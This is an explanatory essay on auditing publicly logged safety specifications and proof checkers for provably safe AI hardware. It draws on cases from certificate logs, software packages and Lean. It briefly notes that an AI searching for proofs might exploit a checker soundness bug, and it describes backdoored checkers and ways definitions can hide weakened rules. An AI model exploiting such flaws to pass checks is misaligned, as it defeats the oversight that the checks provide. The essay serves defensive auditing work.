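# Recognizing a harmful approval among publicly logged AI safety specifications

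## What a logged approval proves and what it leaves open

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of research proposals that would give an AI system a mathematical guarantee of safety, ideally a formal proof, where developers today rely mostly on tests. In some versions, hardware such as a chip, a drone or a DNA synthesiser would not operate until it had checked a proof that the software controlling it meets an approved safety rule. Some organisation has to approve those rules, and a public log can show every approval it signs, but not whether the approved rule protects anyone. To determine that, an auditor has to find any bad approval among a great many ordinary ones.

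### A guarantee in three parts

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term and built the guarantee from three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies evidence that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, that evidence is a proof that anyone can audit.

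Take a delivery drone that may fly only with a proof of this rule: whenever the wind is at most 12 metres per second, the drone stays at least 10 metres from any person. Write w(t) for the wind speed and d(t) for the distance to the nearest person at time t. The specification is then:

*for every moment t of the flight, if w(t) ≤ 12, then d(t) ≥ 10.*

The rule requires nothing when the wind is above 12 metres per second, so another rule would have to keep the drone on the ground in a gale.

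The drone's software outputs motor commands, not distances. Only the world model connects a motor command to a place in the air, using the flight dynamics, the strength of gusts, the error of the sensors and the speed at which somebody might run towards the drone. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify relations between inputs and outputs but not between inputs and outcomes. People are especially hard to model, so one option is for the model to allow a whole set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what a person will do. For example, a pedestrian may go in any direction, up to some top speed, and the proof has to hold for every such movement.

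The guarantee is proved "relative to the world model", so it may not hold in the real world if the model is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee proved over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in 10,000 and the run lasts 10,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37 percent. Whoever approves the drone rule therefore also approves a world model, and a good rule can fail if that model was built carelessly.

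Much of this has yet to be achieved. The same authors rank specifications on a scale from 0 to 7, where 7 would encode everything people might want in every context. A hand-written rule for one limited property, like the drone's, is at level 3. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) points to encouraging early results but still presents world models that are both learned and formally analysable as a vision for the next generation of agents.

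### Hardware that demands a proof

A year before the framework was named, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that machines should enforce such proofs themselves. They build on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis, in which a program comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. The original applications were modest, such as type safety, which rules out certain programming errors. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find proofs of much more ambitious properties.

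With a *provable contract*, secure hardware allows a physical action, such as a drone taking off or a processor running a program, only after testing compliance with a formal specification. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to drug approval, where a company must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug, but enforcement of the contract would be fully automatic.

Contracts need changing, so they propose *provable meta-contracts*, which constrain how anyone may create or modify other contracts. A meta-contract might fix a voting procedure for updates, or it might require every contract to obey local law or, at the highest level, to satisfy some encoding of basic human values. The difference matters to an auditor because a voting procedure settles only who has to agree, while a requirement on content would stop some bad contracts automatically. But somebody has to write that requirement in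 formal terms too, and it can be too weak in all the same ways as a contract.

The whole arrangement depends on a *proof checker*, a program that reads a formal proof and accepts or rejects it. Checking a proof is mechanical, even though finding one can take an enormous search. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for Metamath, a minimal language for formal mathematics, that is only 300 lines of Python. Because checking is so much simpler than finding, they can leave nearly everything else to machines. In *Provably safe systems*, AI may write the code and the proof "but not the proof-checker", and people have to understand only the specifications and the checker.

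Proof assistants, the programs in which people and AI systems develop proofs, typically rely on a small trusted core called the *kernel* to check each proof. The rest of the program can search and guess freely, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes OpenAI's mathematical work of October 2026 as following this pattern, with a statistical model proposing candidate proofs and the kernel of the proof assistant Lean accepting or rejecting each one, however the model had arrived at it. The paper also explains why a safety claim needs a proof. "This program has no exploit" is a claim about every possible input, so no finite list of passed tests can establish it.

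### Why the hardware needs somebody's signature

A chip cannot determine which specification to require, so it needs a list of acceptable ones. If it accepted a proof of compliance with any specification, it would stop nobody, because every program satisfies a specification that forbids nothing, and the proof is one line long. If the manufacturer fixed the list at the factory, nobody could later correct a mistake in a rule, tighten a rule after an accident or replace a world model that turned out to be wrong. An outside party therefore has to be able to change the list, and the chip has to verify, using digital signatures, that changes come from that party. The chip holds a public key and accepts a specification or a proof checker only if the holder of the matching private key, called the *signing authority*, has signed it.

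The most detailed design for such an authority is for AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a processor that sits inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, monitors how a chip is used, and can block workloads that break the rules. The rules and the logic that checks them can change if and only if enough pre-specified stakeholders authorise the change. An update may also alter the conditions for accepting later updates.

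A companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), details a workable version. The approvers are major states or groups of states, whose public keys go into the processor during assembly. All of them must sign a rule change. Each update expires, perhaps after three months, but some fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, can extend it if talks on a new one fail. These rules are firmware and need not be formal specifications with proofs, but almost the same approval mechanism would work for such specifications.

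Expiry dates in that design produce a steady stream of approvals for an auditor to review, at least four a year for each set of rules if the rules last three months, and most will be routine. A relaxed rule is not suspicious in itself, since one regime that Aarne and Petrie describe would begin by banning all computing workloads above a moderate size and then add exceptions over the years.

Requiring every approver's signature lets any of them block a change that another openly wants, if they can see it is bad. It protects much less against a flaw that nobody notices, or that only its author knows about. Aarne and Petrie take this possibility seriously, citing long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards.

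### How a transparency log works

If the drone checked only for a signature, the authority could sign a lax specification and secretly give it to one favoured operator. A *transparency log* can prevent this. It is a public, append-only record in which anybody can detect if an entry is later deleted or altered. Such logs are modelled on those for web certificates, the signed documents that let a browser confirm it has reached the real site of, say, a bank. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling note in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) that the same mechanism could log any form of binary data.

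The log runs each entry through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In practice, nobody can find two different inputs with the same fingerprint. The log then hashes these fingerprints in pairs and repeats the process on the results, forming a tree, until a single hash is left, the *root*. Changing one character in any entry changes the root.

Suppose the log has seven entries, numbered 0 to 6, and an auditor wants to confirm that entry 3 is among them. The log supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 2, the joint hash of entries 0 and 1, and the joint hash of entries 4 to 6. The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with these three hashes in that order. If the final hash equals the published root, entry 3 is in the tree. The three supplied hashes are an *inclusion proof*. The length of such a proof grows with the logarithm of the log's size,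 so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes.

A *consistency proof* shows that a longer log still contains the shorter one intact. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had six entries. The log supplies the joint hash of entries 0 to 3, the joint hash of entries 4 and 5, and the hash of the new entry 6. The first two hashes must combine to give the saved root, and all three must combine to give the new root. If the operator had deleted or edited any of the first six entries, at least one of these comparisons would fail.

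Together with the authority's signature, these proofs establish that someone holding the authority's key signed this string of bytes, that the log has it at this position, and that nobody removed or changed it between the roots the auditor compared.

Even that much is uncertain if the log is dishonest, because its operator could show different versions to different people. Laurie and colleagues leave the remedy to other mechanisms, so auditors have to compare the roots they have seen. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), extends the certificate scheme to other kinds of signed statements and describes more limits on what a log proves. Entries appear in the order the log registered them, which may not be the order in which they were signed. An entry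 may contain only the hash of a document that is too large or too sensitive to submit, in which case the log proves the approval of a text that the auditor still has to obtain. A signer can also decline to register some statements, so under the IETF standard nobody should accept a statement without a *receipt*, the log's signed proof of inclusion. The drone's hardware therefore has to require a receipt as well as a signature, or the secret approval becomes possible again.

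None of this verifies the content of a statement. A signer can make a false statement deliberately or by accident, and according to the IETF standard, registering it "only proves it was produced by an Issuer". Transparency allows signers to be held accountable afterward, provided that somebody checks the log.

The owner of a domain usually knows which web certificates it requested, so it can immediately recognize one it didn't. Nobody can check a safety specification this way. The pedestrian under the drone did not request the rule and has no list to compare it with. An auditor has to read the logged entry and work out what the rule permits.

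### What the drone's entry would hold

The IETF format requires a statement to include the signer's identity and an identifier for the statement's subject. A signer who later amends the statement should reuse both so that readers can match the versions. The authority decides what else to include. For the drone rule, an entry complete enough to audit would need roughly the following.

| Part of the entry | Content for the drone rule |
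|---|---|
| Specification | The formula for wind and distance, in a formal language, byte for byte |
| Definitions | What counts as a person, where on the drone the distance begins, over what interval the wind speed is an average |
| World model | Flight dynamics, limits on gusts, sensor errors, top speed of a person |
| Logic | The formal system and the axioms that a proof may use |
| Proof checker | Hashes of the approved checker's source code and of the program that the drone runs |
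| Predecessor | The identifier of the version that this one replaces, or a note that it is the first |
| Validity | Start date and expiry date |
| Approval | Name of the authority, subject identifier, signatures |

The table does not include the proof because each new release of the drone's control program would come with its own proof that it satisfies the approved specification. The drone would check that proof before take-off. An approved proof checker would have its own entry, with its source code, build instructions and predecessor.

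### Two kinds of harmful approval

A *harmful approval* is a validly signed and logged entry that lets unsafe systems through. Malice and honest error can produce the same entry, so the definition does not depend on motive.

One kind is a weakened specification, which permits some behaviour that its predecessor forbade and that puts people at risk. If the 10 in the drone rule is changed to a 1, for example, the drone may pass a metre from somebody's face in light wind. The damage is limited to the systems that the rule governs. Its cause is in the text, so an auditor can in principle find it by comparing the old rule with the new one. The test is whether the old rule already permitted everything the new one permits, a relation logicians call *refinement*.

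The other kind is a proof checker that accepts a proof of something false. The flaw is a *soundness bug* if it is accidental and a backdoor if somebody put it there on purpose. It does far more damage than a weak rule because anything can be proved from a contradiction. An attacker who can get the checker to accept a proof that 0 = 1 needs only a few more lines to derive "this program keeps the drone 10 metres from any person" for a program that doesn't. The same method works for the rules on DNA synthesisers and AI training runs, and for every other specification whose proofs go through that checker. Kang and Kim make consistency a condition of any assurance for this reason. They add that the formal system must be fixed before anyone chooses the statement to prove, since a system picked afterwards to suit the statement could prove whatever its author liked. An authority that can replace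 the checker at will could pick a system in this way.

When the checker is bad, every specification on the log still reads correctly. The drone rule, with its 10 metres and 12 metres per second, is still right, so a reviewer who studies it will not find the problem. The damage is also harder to repair than that from a weak specification, which the authority can replace, knowing which systems to examine again. A bad checker puts every proof it ever accepted in doubt. Many of those proofs will turn out to be fine, but nobody can tell which until a sound checker has gone through them all.

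A checker of a few hundred lines has little room for soundness bugs, but the checkers in serious use are larger, and soundness bugs were found in Lean as recently as 2026. A bug that nobody knows about may do no harm for years, but an AI system that searches for anything the checker will accept might find it without any person intending it.

### Where evidence can come from

There is no known log of formal AI safety specifications, so there is no record of anyone catching a harmful approval in one. The evidence on how an auditor might do this comes from five fields where people have had to find bad items among properly authorised ones. Web certificates have public logs and people who monitor them. Software packages provide examples of what happens when a malicious release goes out through the normal channels. Cloud access rules, which state who may do what with a company's data, are formal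 enough for a program to compare two versions. In cryptographic standards, experts have suspected deliberate weaknesses in openly published texts, and proof assistants have had real soundness bugs. These fields seldom involve a model of the physical world, so their lessons about comparing texts and testing checkers should apply to the drone more safely than anything they suggest about whether 10 metres is far enough.

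## Choosing which entries to examine

Nobody can closely study thousands of approvals a year, so an auditor first has to decide which ones to read. Two cases from existing logs show that harmful entries can stay public for a long time without anyone identifying them.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a free service at 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. A device that connects over an encrypted channel checks a certificate to confirm that it has reached Cloudflare. An impostor with a certificate for 1.1.1.1 could pose as the service if the device trusted the certificate's issuer and the impostor could intercept the traffic.

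Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian certificate authority called Fina issued twelve TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. The timeline in Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) shows that Fina revoked one within a minute and left another valid for more than three months. All twelve were in public logs. Cloudflare operates some of these logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about certificates they did not request, but it missed all twelve for a year and a half.

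Cloudflare blames three failures of its own. Its monitor did not alert on certificates issued to IP addresses. Alerts would have been of limited use anyway, because the company had not built enough filtering and manages too many names for staff to review every certificate by hand. Cloudflare also had not switched on alerts for all its domains, because the monitoring was so noisy.

Outsiders eventually found the certificates, and one posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's vulnerability disclosure programme received two reports, on 2 September and early on 3 September, but staff misjudged both. Later that morning the right team saw a post on a public mailing list, and Cloudflare declared an incident 69 minutes later. Finding the right entry therefore achieves little unless the warning reaches someone who will act on it.

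Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Fina said its staff had been testing the live system and had entered the address by mistake. Perincic's incident report for Fina, *Financijska agencija (Fina): Mis-issued certificates*, counts 13 affected certificates, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address belonging to Oracle. Fina regularly reviewed a sample of its certificates but had mistakenly left test certificates out of the sample.

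*Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed the three certificates for 1.1.1.1 that were still valid on 3 September. By the next evening, another participant in the same discussion had run one search over Fina's certificates and found several with different faults, such as private network addresses and domain names containing spaces. Fina's investigation had started with only the two addresses already reported. An auditor who confirms one bad entry should immediately search for others from the same source.

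### A backdoor in a working log

Go programmers usually download packages, called modules, from a Google-run mirror that keeps a copy of each version. An append-only log records a hash of every version's source code. According to Google's *Supply chain security for Go, Part 2* (2023), the log ensures that all users see the same code for a given version.

More than 8,000 other packages depend on the database module BoltDB. In November 2021, a malicious copy entered the mirror under the similar name boltdb-go. *Go Supply Chain Attack* (Boychenko, 2025), a report for the security company Socket, reconstructs what happened. The attacker published version 1.3.1 on the code-hosting site GitHub, and the mirror fetched and stored it. The attacker then moved the version label on GitHub to point to clean code. After that, anyone who reviewed the code on GitHub saw nothing wrong, but Go's standard tools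 still installed the stored malicious copy.

When a program opened its database, the backdoor connected to the attacker's server and ran whatever commands came back. The attacker hid the server's address in a few large numbers with names such as "MaxMemSize", which looked like ordinary database settings. Socket published its findings on 4 February 2025, more than three years after the mirror stored the module. A day later, the Go Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Report* (2025) listed the module as a malicious typosquat, meaning a package whose name imitates another's.

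The log had worked as intended. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system*, a guide for people who build such logs, says a Go entry claims that this module, at this version, has only this hash. Anyone can test that claim by checking that each version appears at most once. The boltdb-go entry would have passed, because the claim was true. An alert on BoltDB's own name would not have gone off, because the attacker never published anything under that name.

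### Nobody owns a specification

Cloudflare could have recognised from its own records that Fina's certificates were wrong. The *Claimant Model*, a design document from the open-source transparency log project Trillian, requires every system built around such a log to have a *verifier* who can tell whether a logged claim is false. Only the domain's owner can do this for a web certificate, but a safety specification has no owner to do it.

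The closest equivalent is the signing authority, which can compare the log with its own records and spot an entry that a thief signed with a stolen key. This check takes little effort, and the authority should run it on every entry, but it cannot reveal a harmful specification that the authority did approve. Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, a set of worksheets for log designers, makes the same distinction for phone updates. The manufacturer can recognise an update that it did not make, but somebody, such as a security firm, has to analyse the software to find out whether an update is malicious.

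Trillian adds that a claim must be falsifiable and that a claim with several parts needs a verifier for each part. "The authority approved this drone rule, and the rule is safe" has two parts, and the second is very hard to refute before an accident. The authority could help by committing to a narrower claim in each entry, such as "this version permits nothing that the previous one forbade, except flights over closed roads". Anyone could refute that by finding one flight away from closed roads that the new version permits and the previous one forbade. Without such commitments, the auditor has to judge the content of every entry from scratch, and needs some way to narrow down which entries to examine.

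### How many alarms are real

Suppose a log receives 5,000 entries a year, 5 of them harmful. An automated screening test flags 90 percent of the harmful entries and 2 percent of the legitimate ones. On average, it flags 4.5 harmful entries and about 100 legitimate ones, so only about 4 percent of the roughly 104 alarms are real. These numbers are invented, but any real test would have the same problem.

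That is still far better than reading at random. Unmitigated Risk (2025), a blog on certificate security, mentions audits that are supposed to cover about 3 percent of the certificates issued. An auditor who read a random 3 percent of this log would open 150 entries and have a 14 percent chance of seeing any of the five harmful ones. But about 22 alarms are false for each real one, and a reader who has just dismissed 22 in a row may not look carefully at the next.

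A second test can make it much easier to identify harmful entries if its errors are independent of the first test's. Before any test, the odds that an entry is harmful are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. The first test is 45 times as likely to flag a harmful entry as a legitimate one (90 percent against 2 percent), so one flag raises the odds to 45 to 999. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the entry, the odds rise by another factor of 45 to 2,025 to 999, or about 2 to 1.

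| Rule for raising an alarm | Harmful entries flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| Both tests flag the entry, errors independent | 4.05 | 2 | 67% |
| Both tests flag the entry, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 4.05 | 50 | 7.5% |
| Either test flags the entry, errors independent | 4.95 | 198 | 2.4% |

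Requiring both alarms nearly doubles the expected number of harmful entries missed each year, from 0.5 to 0.95. Most of the benefit also disappears if the tests make the same mistakes. Two programs that both react to long, complicated changes, for example, will flag many of the same harmless entries. A test of the rule's text and a test of who signed it and when are more likely to err independently.

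Experience with software packages supports this. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Combining tools worked slightly better than using the best tool alone. The gain depended on how many malicious packages the second tool caught that the first had missed, minus the false alarms it added, so adding a noisy tool to a good one could make the results worse. The best combination was 97 percent accurate, but almost half the packages in that benchmark were malicious. If only one entry in a thousand were bad, most alarms would be false at the same error rates.

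*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested its detector under more realistic conditions, on 91,949 packages from PyPI, the Python registry, over 37 days. Set to flag only 0.1 percent of legitimate packages, the detector found an average of 2.48 malicious packages a day and raised 2.18 false alarms, so slightly more than half of its alarms were real. It found about one malicious package per thousand scanned, the same proportion as in the invented log. At a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, reviewers would have had to dismiss about 50 legitimate packages a day.

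People stop using tools that raise too many false alarms. PyPI began a scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of false alarms, according to Montaruli and colleagues. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports that analysts of PyPI packages face more than 4,000 false alerts a week and that organisations respond by turning tools off or loosening their settings. Cloudflare left some of its alerts off for much the same reason.

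A 90 percent detection rate may also drop when attackers know the test. Montaruli and colleagues rewrote malicious packages to look different but do the same thing, and the disguised versions got past several existing detectors 87 percent of the time. Detectors can also become less effective over time, as one did in the study by Guo and colleagues, falling from 87 percent to 39 percent between 2021 and 2023 as attackers moved to very short pieces of code that resembled ordinary packages. Researchers can measure a detector on thousands of known malicious packages, but no such collection of harmful specifications exists, so an auditor would have to estimate the error rates another way, for example by planting test entries.

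### Warning signs

No one has measured which features of an entry predict a harmful specification. The best available candidates come from the fields already described and from financial auditing, where auditors have long searched for fraud among properly recorded transactions. PCAOB's *Audit Focus* (2025), staff guidance from the US body that oversees company auditors, lists features that fraudulent bookkeeping entries often share. Six signs seem usable on a log of specifications, although each will also flag innocent entries.

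A rare issuer is the easiest sign to compute. The Fina unit that issued the certificates had about 201 unexpired ones, which Unmitigated Risk puts at under 0.00002 percent of the web's total. PCAOB similarly lists entries made by people who do not normally make them. On a log with only one signing authority, the equivalent would be an unfamiliar drafting team or an unusual combination of approvers. But large issuers also fail, and iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* recalls that Symantec, a major security company, and its partners wrongly issued certificates for several domains, including google.com. An insider in the office that drafts most of the rules would never trigger this sign. AUASB's *Additional Considerations that May Inform the Auditor When Selecting Journal Entries*, an Australian guidance document, offers a better sign for that case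 when it warns about one person both authorising and recording a transaction. An auditor of specifications could look for rules whose drafter also reviewed them.

An entry with no predecessor deserves attention because the auditor has nothing to compare it with. Someone who wanted to weaken the drone rule could leave it alone and submit a lax "first version" for a supposedly new class of delivery aircraft. The boltdb-go attacker similarly put a new name beside an established one. The mirror's record for that module also lacked the usual reference to the exact source code on GitHub. Most first versions will be innocent, since new kinds of machine need new rules. The auditor can tell many of these cases apart by searching the log for an earlier rule that covers the same machines.

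Unusual timing is weaker evidence. The PCAOB warns about entries made at the end of an accounting period with little or no explanation, and an approval signed late on the last day before the old rule expires would look similar. But if rules expire every three months, honest approvals will also pile up before the deadline, and a malicious signer can choose an ordinary day. An approval withdrawn soon after it was signed, as several of Fina's certificates were, is harder to disguise. An attacker needs a lax rule for only one drone flight, so auditors should keep withdrawn and expired entries among those they might examine.

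If fifty specifications share a definition of "person", a small edit to that definition changes all fifty without altering their own text. Something similar happened at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. JupiterOne's *Understanding Suspicious Updates to AWS Managed Policies* describes a support role that every new AWS account receives automatically. In December 2021, AWS added permission to read customers' stored files to the policy that governs this role. AWS reversed the change after about eight and a half hours, called it inadvertent, and said that its support systems could not have used the permission (AWS, 2021).

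This sign is weakened by how many legitimate changes also show it. AWS's *Amazon managed policies for Amazon Web Services Support* lists one update to the same policy in June 2025 that added 257 permissions and another in October 2026 that added 152. An alarm on every edit would be nearly useless. Alarms would be more informative if the auditor ranked edits by how many specifications depend on the definition and by what the edit newly allows. In the AWS case, the permission to read customers' files stood out because of what it allowed.

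New versions of the proof checker are a special case because a bad one does much more damage than a bad rule. Most new versions will be harmless, and some will be urgent fixes for soundness bugs, so holding them all back for months would also be dangerous. But there should be few enough to examine every one. An auditor can use a very sensitive test on a small group of entries because even a high false-alarm rate produces few false alarms. Montaruli and colleagues also ran their detector on just the 1,596 packages that a large company used. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, a hundred times the rate they chose for PyPI, it raised only 1.24 false alarms a day.

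Emergency exceptions are worth reading because they may skip the normal review. Some are plainly justified. After a flood, rescue drones may have to come much closer to people than 10 metres, and people could die waiting for a full audit. The auditor can check afterward that such an approval covered only the rescue and has expired. The danger is that an exception becomes a permanent category that nobody examines. Fina's written rules had allowed its internal test certificates since June 2019, five years before it issued the first one for 1.1.1.1, and its reviewers paid them little attention.

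An entry marked as a test should not be exempt from examination if real hardware would accept it. Test entries do cause many false alarms. *MalGuard* (2025) flagged 144 of 64,348 PyPI packages, of which 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were harmless test demos. But Fina's certificates also looked like tests, with domain names such as test1.hr and a fictional company called TEST D.D.

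### Drawing up the reading list

Before scoring entries, the auditor has to confirm that the pool contains every entry. PCAOB staff repeatedly find financial auditors who never tested whether they had received all the entries. A transparency log makes this test easier, because the auditor can download every entry, recompute the root and compare it with the published one. The auditor should then count the entries by type and check that the screening software can read each type. Cloudflare's monitor would have failed that check for IP addresses.

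New checker versions, emergency exceptions, and edits to the most widely used definitions are few or important enough to read in full, whether or not they trigger an alarm. The auditor can rank ordinary rule changes by the combined evidence from the tests and signs, and start at the top. Several signs that usually occur together should count for little more than one. For example, a first version from a new drafting team is to be expected when the authority starts regulating a new kind of machine.

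A small random sample of the unflagged entries is worth adding, mainly to find common errors that the tests don't check for, like the malformed names in Fina's other certificates. It is unlikely to catch a rare harmful entry. In the invented log, the first test misses half a harmful entry a year on average, and a random 100 of the remaining 4,900 or so entries would include a missed one only about 1 percent of the time.

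The order in which an auditor reads entries also depends on when approvals take effect. Trillian distinguishes systems that act on a claim and check it later from systems that wait for the check. If drones accept a new rule as soon as it appears on the log, the auditor can review it only after it takes effect. The authority could delay most changes that relax a rule by, say, two weeks, and let urgent corrections through at once. The auditor would then start with the relaxations closest to taking effect.

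Auditors should also write down why they skipped any entry that met their own criteria. One common deficiency the PCAOB reports is that some auditors defined the characteristics of a suspicious entry, found entries that had them, and then tested only some or none of those entries without an adequate reason.

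## Establishing exactly what was approved

Suppose the auditor opens a new version of the drone rule and finds exactly the same formula as before. In light wind, the drone must still stay at least 10 metres from any person. But "person" is defined in another file, where its meaning has changed from any human being in the area to a person detected by the front camera. The drone may now fly backwards into somebody without breaking the rule, and it can comply above a crowd by turning its camera away.

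The meaning of a specification depends on its text and on every definition, library and world-model file that the text relies on, directly or indirectly. Before asking whether the new version is safe, the auditor has to collect all of these, identify the exact version of each by its hash, expand the definitions, and compare the expanded old and new specifications.

### Following the definitions down

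The auditor starts by collecting definitions for the terms in the formula. For d(t) in the drone rule, these are the definitions of "distance" and "person". The new definition of "person" uses "detected", so the auditor also needs the model of the camera, and continues in this way until no new terms turn up. The auditor can leave out proofs, because a proof affects whether a statement holds, not what it means.

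Software can collect the definitions a statement depends on. *MechAlign* (2026) describes LeanTrace, a program for Lean that follows a statement's definitions until it reaches a standard library, where it lists the terms the statement uses but does not open their definitions. Stopping there is reasonable for Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, because experts check what goes into it. It would be risky for safety rules, since a definition as widely used as "person" would probably be in a shared library. The auditor should follow the definitions into the library too, or at least confirm that the library has not changed since the last review.

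Hashes make that easy to confirm. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, combine them so that a single fingerprint covers a statement and everything under it. For a statement or definition d, the fingerprint is

R(d) = H(F(d), {(u, R(u)) : u ∈ D(d)}),

where F(d) is a hash of d's own content, D(d) is the set of terms that d uses directly, and H is a hash function. This works much like the tree in a transparency log. The fingerprint of the drone rule includes that of "distance to the nearest person", which includes that of "person", so the edit to "person" changes all three. The auditor can follow the changed fingerprints down from the rule to the definition that somebody edited.

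ProofPatch also records the versions of Lean and of the libraries, since the same source text can mean something different under another version. If any of these change, the tool sends every earlier review of the file back to the reviewer. This is safe but creates unnecessary work. In a log of safety rules, one library update would reopen every rule that uses the library, including those that use none of the edited definitions.

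A changed fingerprint shows only that something is different. To see what, the auditor replaces each defined term with its definition:

*Old: at every moment t, for every human being x in the area, if w(t) ≤ 12, then the drone is at least 10 metres from x.*

*New: at every moment t, for every human being x in the area whom the front camera detects at t, if w(t) ≤ 12, then the drone is at least 10 metres from x.*

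The added condition is now visible. The files that make up the world model need the same comparison, because changing a fact about gusts or sensors can weaken the guarantee as much as changing a definition.

### How much a text comparison misses

Che and colleagues measured this on Mathlib. They took 229 pairs of consecutive versions of its files and assumed that someone had reviewed all 12,898 theorems in the earlier versions. For 118 of them, the expanded statement or a definition it depends on had changed. The table shows how well several comparison methods found these 118.

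| What the method compares | Theorems sent back for review | Sent back needlessly | Real changes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the theorem's statement | 94 | 54 | 78 |
| The same, plus the text of every definition it names, directly or indirectly | 308 | 237 | 47 |
| The same, plus surrounding commands that can alter the meaning | 1,831 | 1,714 | 1 |
| Text of the whole file | 12,898 | 12,780 | 0 |
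| Expanded statements and definitions | 118 | 0 | 0 |

The score in the last row is perfect by construction, because Che and colleagues define a real change as a difference between the expanded versions. The other rows are informative. Comparing statements as text missed two thirds of the changes, and more than half of its alarms were false, mostly because someone had introduced a new notation for the same thing. An attacker could hide one altered definition among hundreds of such cosmetic edits, and expanding the definitions would remove those edits from the comparison.

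Following the named definitions still missed 47 changes, because some changes affect a statement through something its text does not name. In one case, somebody edited a single line above a definition. The definition's text stayed the same, but Lean interpreted it differently, which changed the expanded content of 26 theorems that used it.

Those 26 theorems still stated the same facts. The new definition was provably equivalent to the old one, but the tool's automatic equality test was too limited to detect this. An auditor should expect many such differences. The comparison finds what changed, but somebody still has to work out whether the change lets a drone do anything new.

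Rerunning all the proofs doesn't establish exactly what was approved, because they can still pass after a function they depend on has changed. Che and colleagues give the example of a function that moves a number into the interval between a lower and an upper limit. A patch swaps the order of two operations inside it. The result is the same whenever the lower limit is below the upper one, but if someone mistakenly enters a lower limit of 5 and an upper limit of 0, the function now turns 7 into 0 instead of 5. Every proof in the file still passes. Five theorems depend on the function, and two of them never mention it by name.

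### How much there is to read

The auditor can concentrate on the definitions that changed, but has to read an entry with no predecessor in full, and the amount of reading varies widely. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) describes a project that gathered its main statements, and all the definitions they need beyond those in Mathlib, into one 170-line file, less than a hundredth of the project's length.

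The company Axiom's computer-checked classification of the finite simple groups is at the other extreme. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on judging such announcements, the file with the final statement imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. About 5,600 of those lines hold the definitions that determine what the statement means. The blog's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are among the most intricate objects in the theorem.

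Length is also a poor guide to how hard a statement is to check. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, examined ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with computer-checked proofs. The proofs took up 20.6 megabytes and the statements only 55.6 kilobytes, so a person had to read less than 0.3 percent of the material. But the statement files introduced 218 definitions, often in place of standard ones in Mathlib, and a reader had to compare each with its usual meaning. They recommend using library definitions wherever they exist.

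An authority that followed this advice would let an auditor check the definition of "person" once instead of once per rule. But since one edit to a shared definition can affect every rule that uses it, the authority would also have to log each change to the library as a separate entry.

### Goldbach's conjecture with the wrong subtraction

The expansion has to include even the most basic operations, such as addition and subtraction. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) demonstrates this with a deliberately misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, a famous unproved claim about sums of primes. Karazoupis modelled it on the statement that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. For example, 20 is the sum of 7 and 13.

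The correct condition is p + q = n. Karazoupis instead required that (p + q) − n be zero, which is weaker in Lean, although it looks equivalent. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so any subtraction that would go below zero returns zero (for example, 6 − 20 = 0). The altered condition therefore requires only that p + q be *at most* n. The primes 3 and 3 satisfy this for every even number from 6 upwards, and the "proof" gives them every time.

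Six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, since the altered statement is true and the proof is valid. Karazoupis then tested the pair with exact arithmetic for 999,998 even numbers, and it added up to the target for only one of them, the number 6.

The proof used standard subtraction and standard primes, with no extra axioms, so an auditor who looked only for unusual definitions would have found none. Comparing the condition with the correct one, or testing it on a single number, would have revealed the change. A safety rule could have the same flaw. Suppose a rule requires d(t) − b(t) ≥ 0, where b(t) is the distance the drone needs to stop, and the author represents both distances in metres as natural numbers. Natural-number subtraction never gives a negative result, so the rule forbids nothing.

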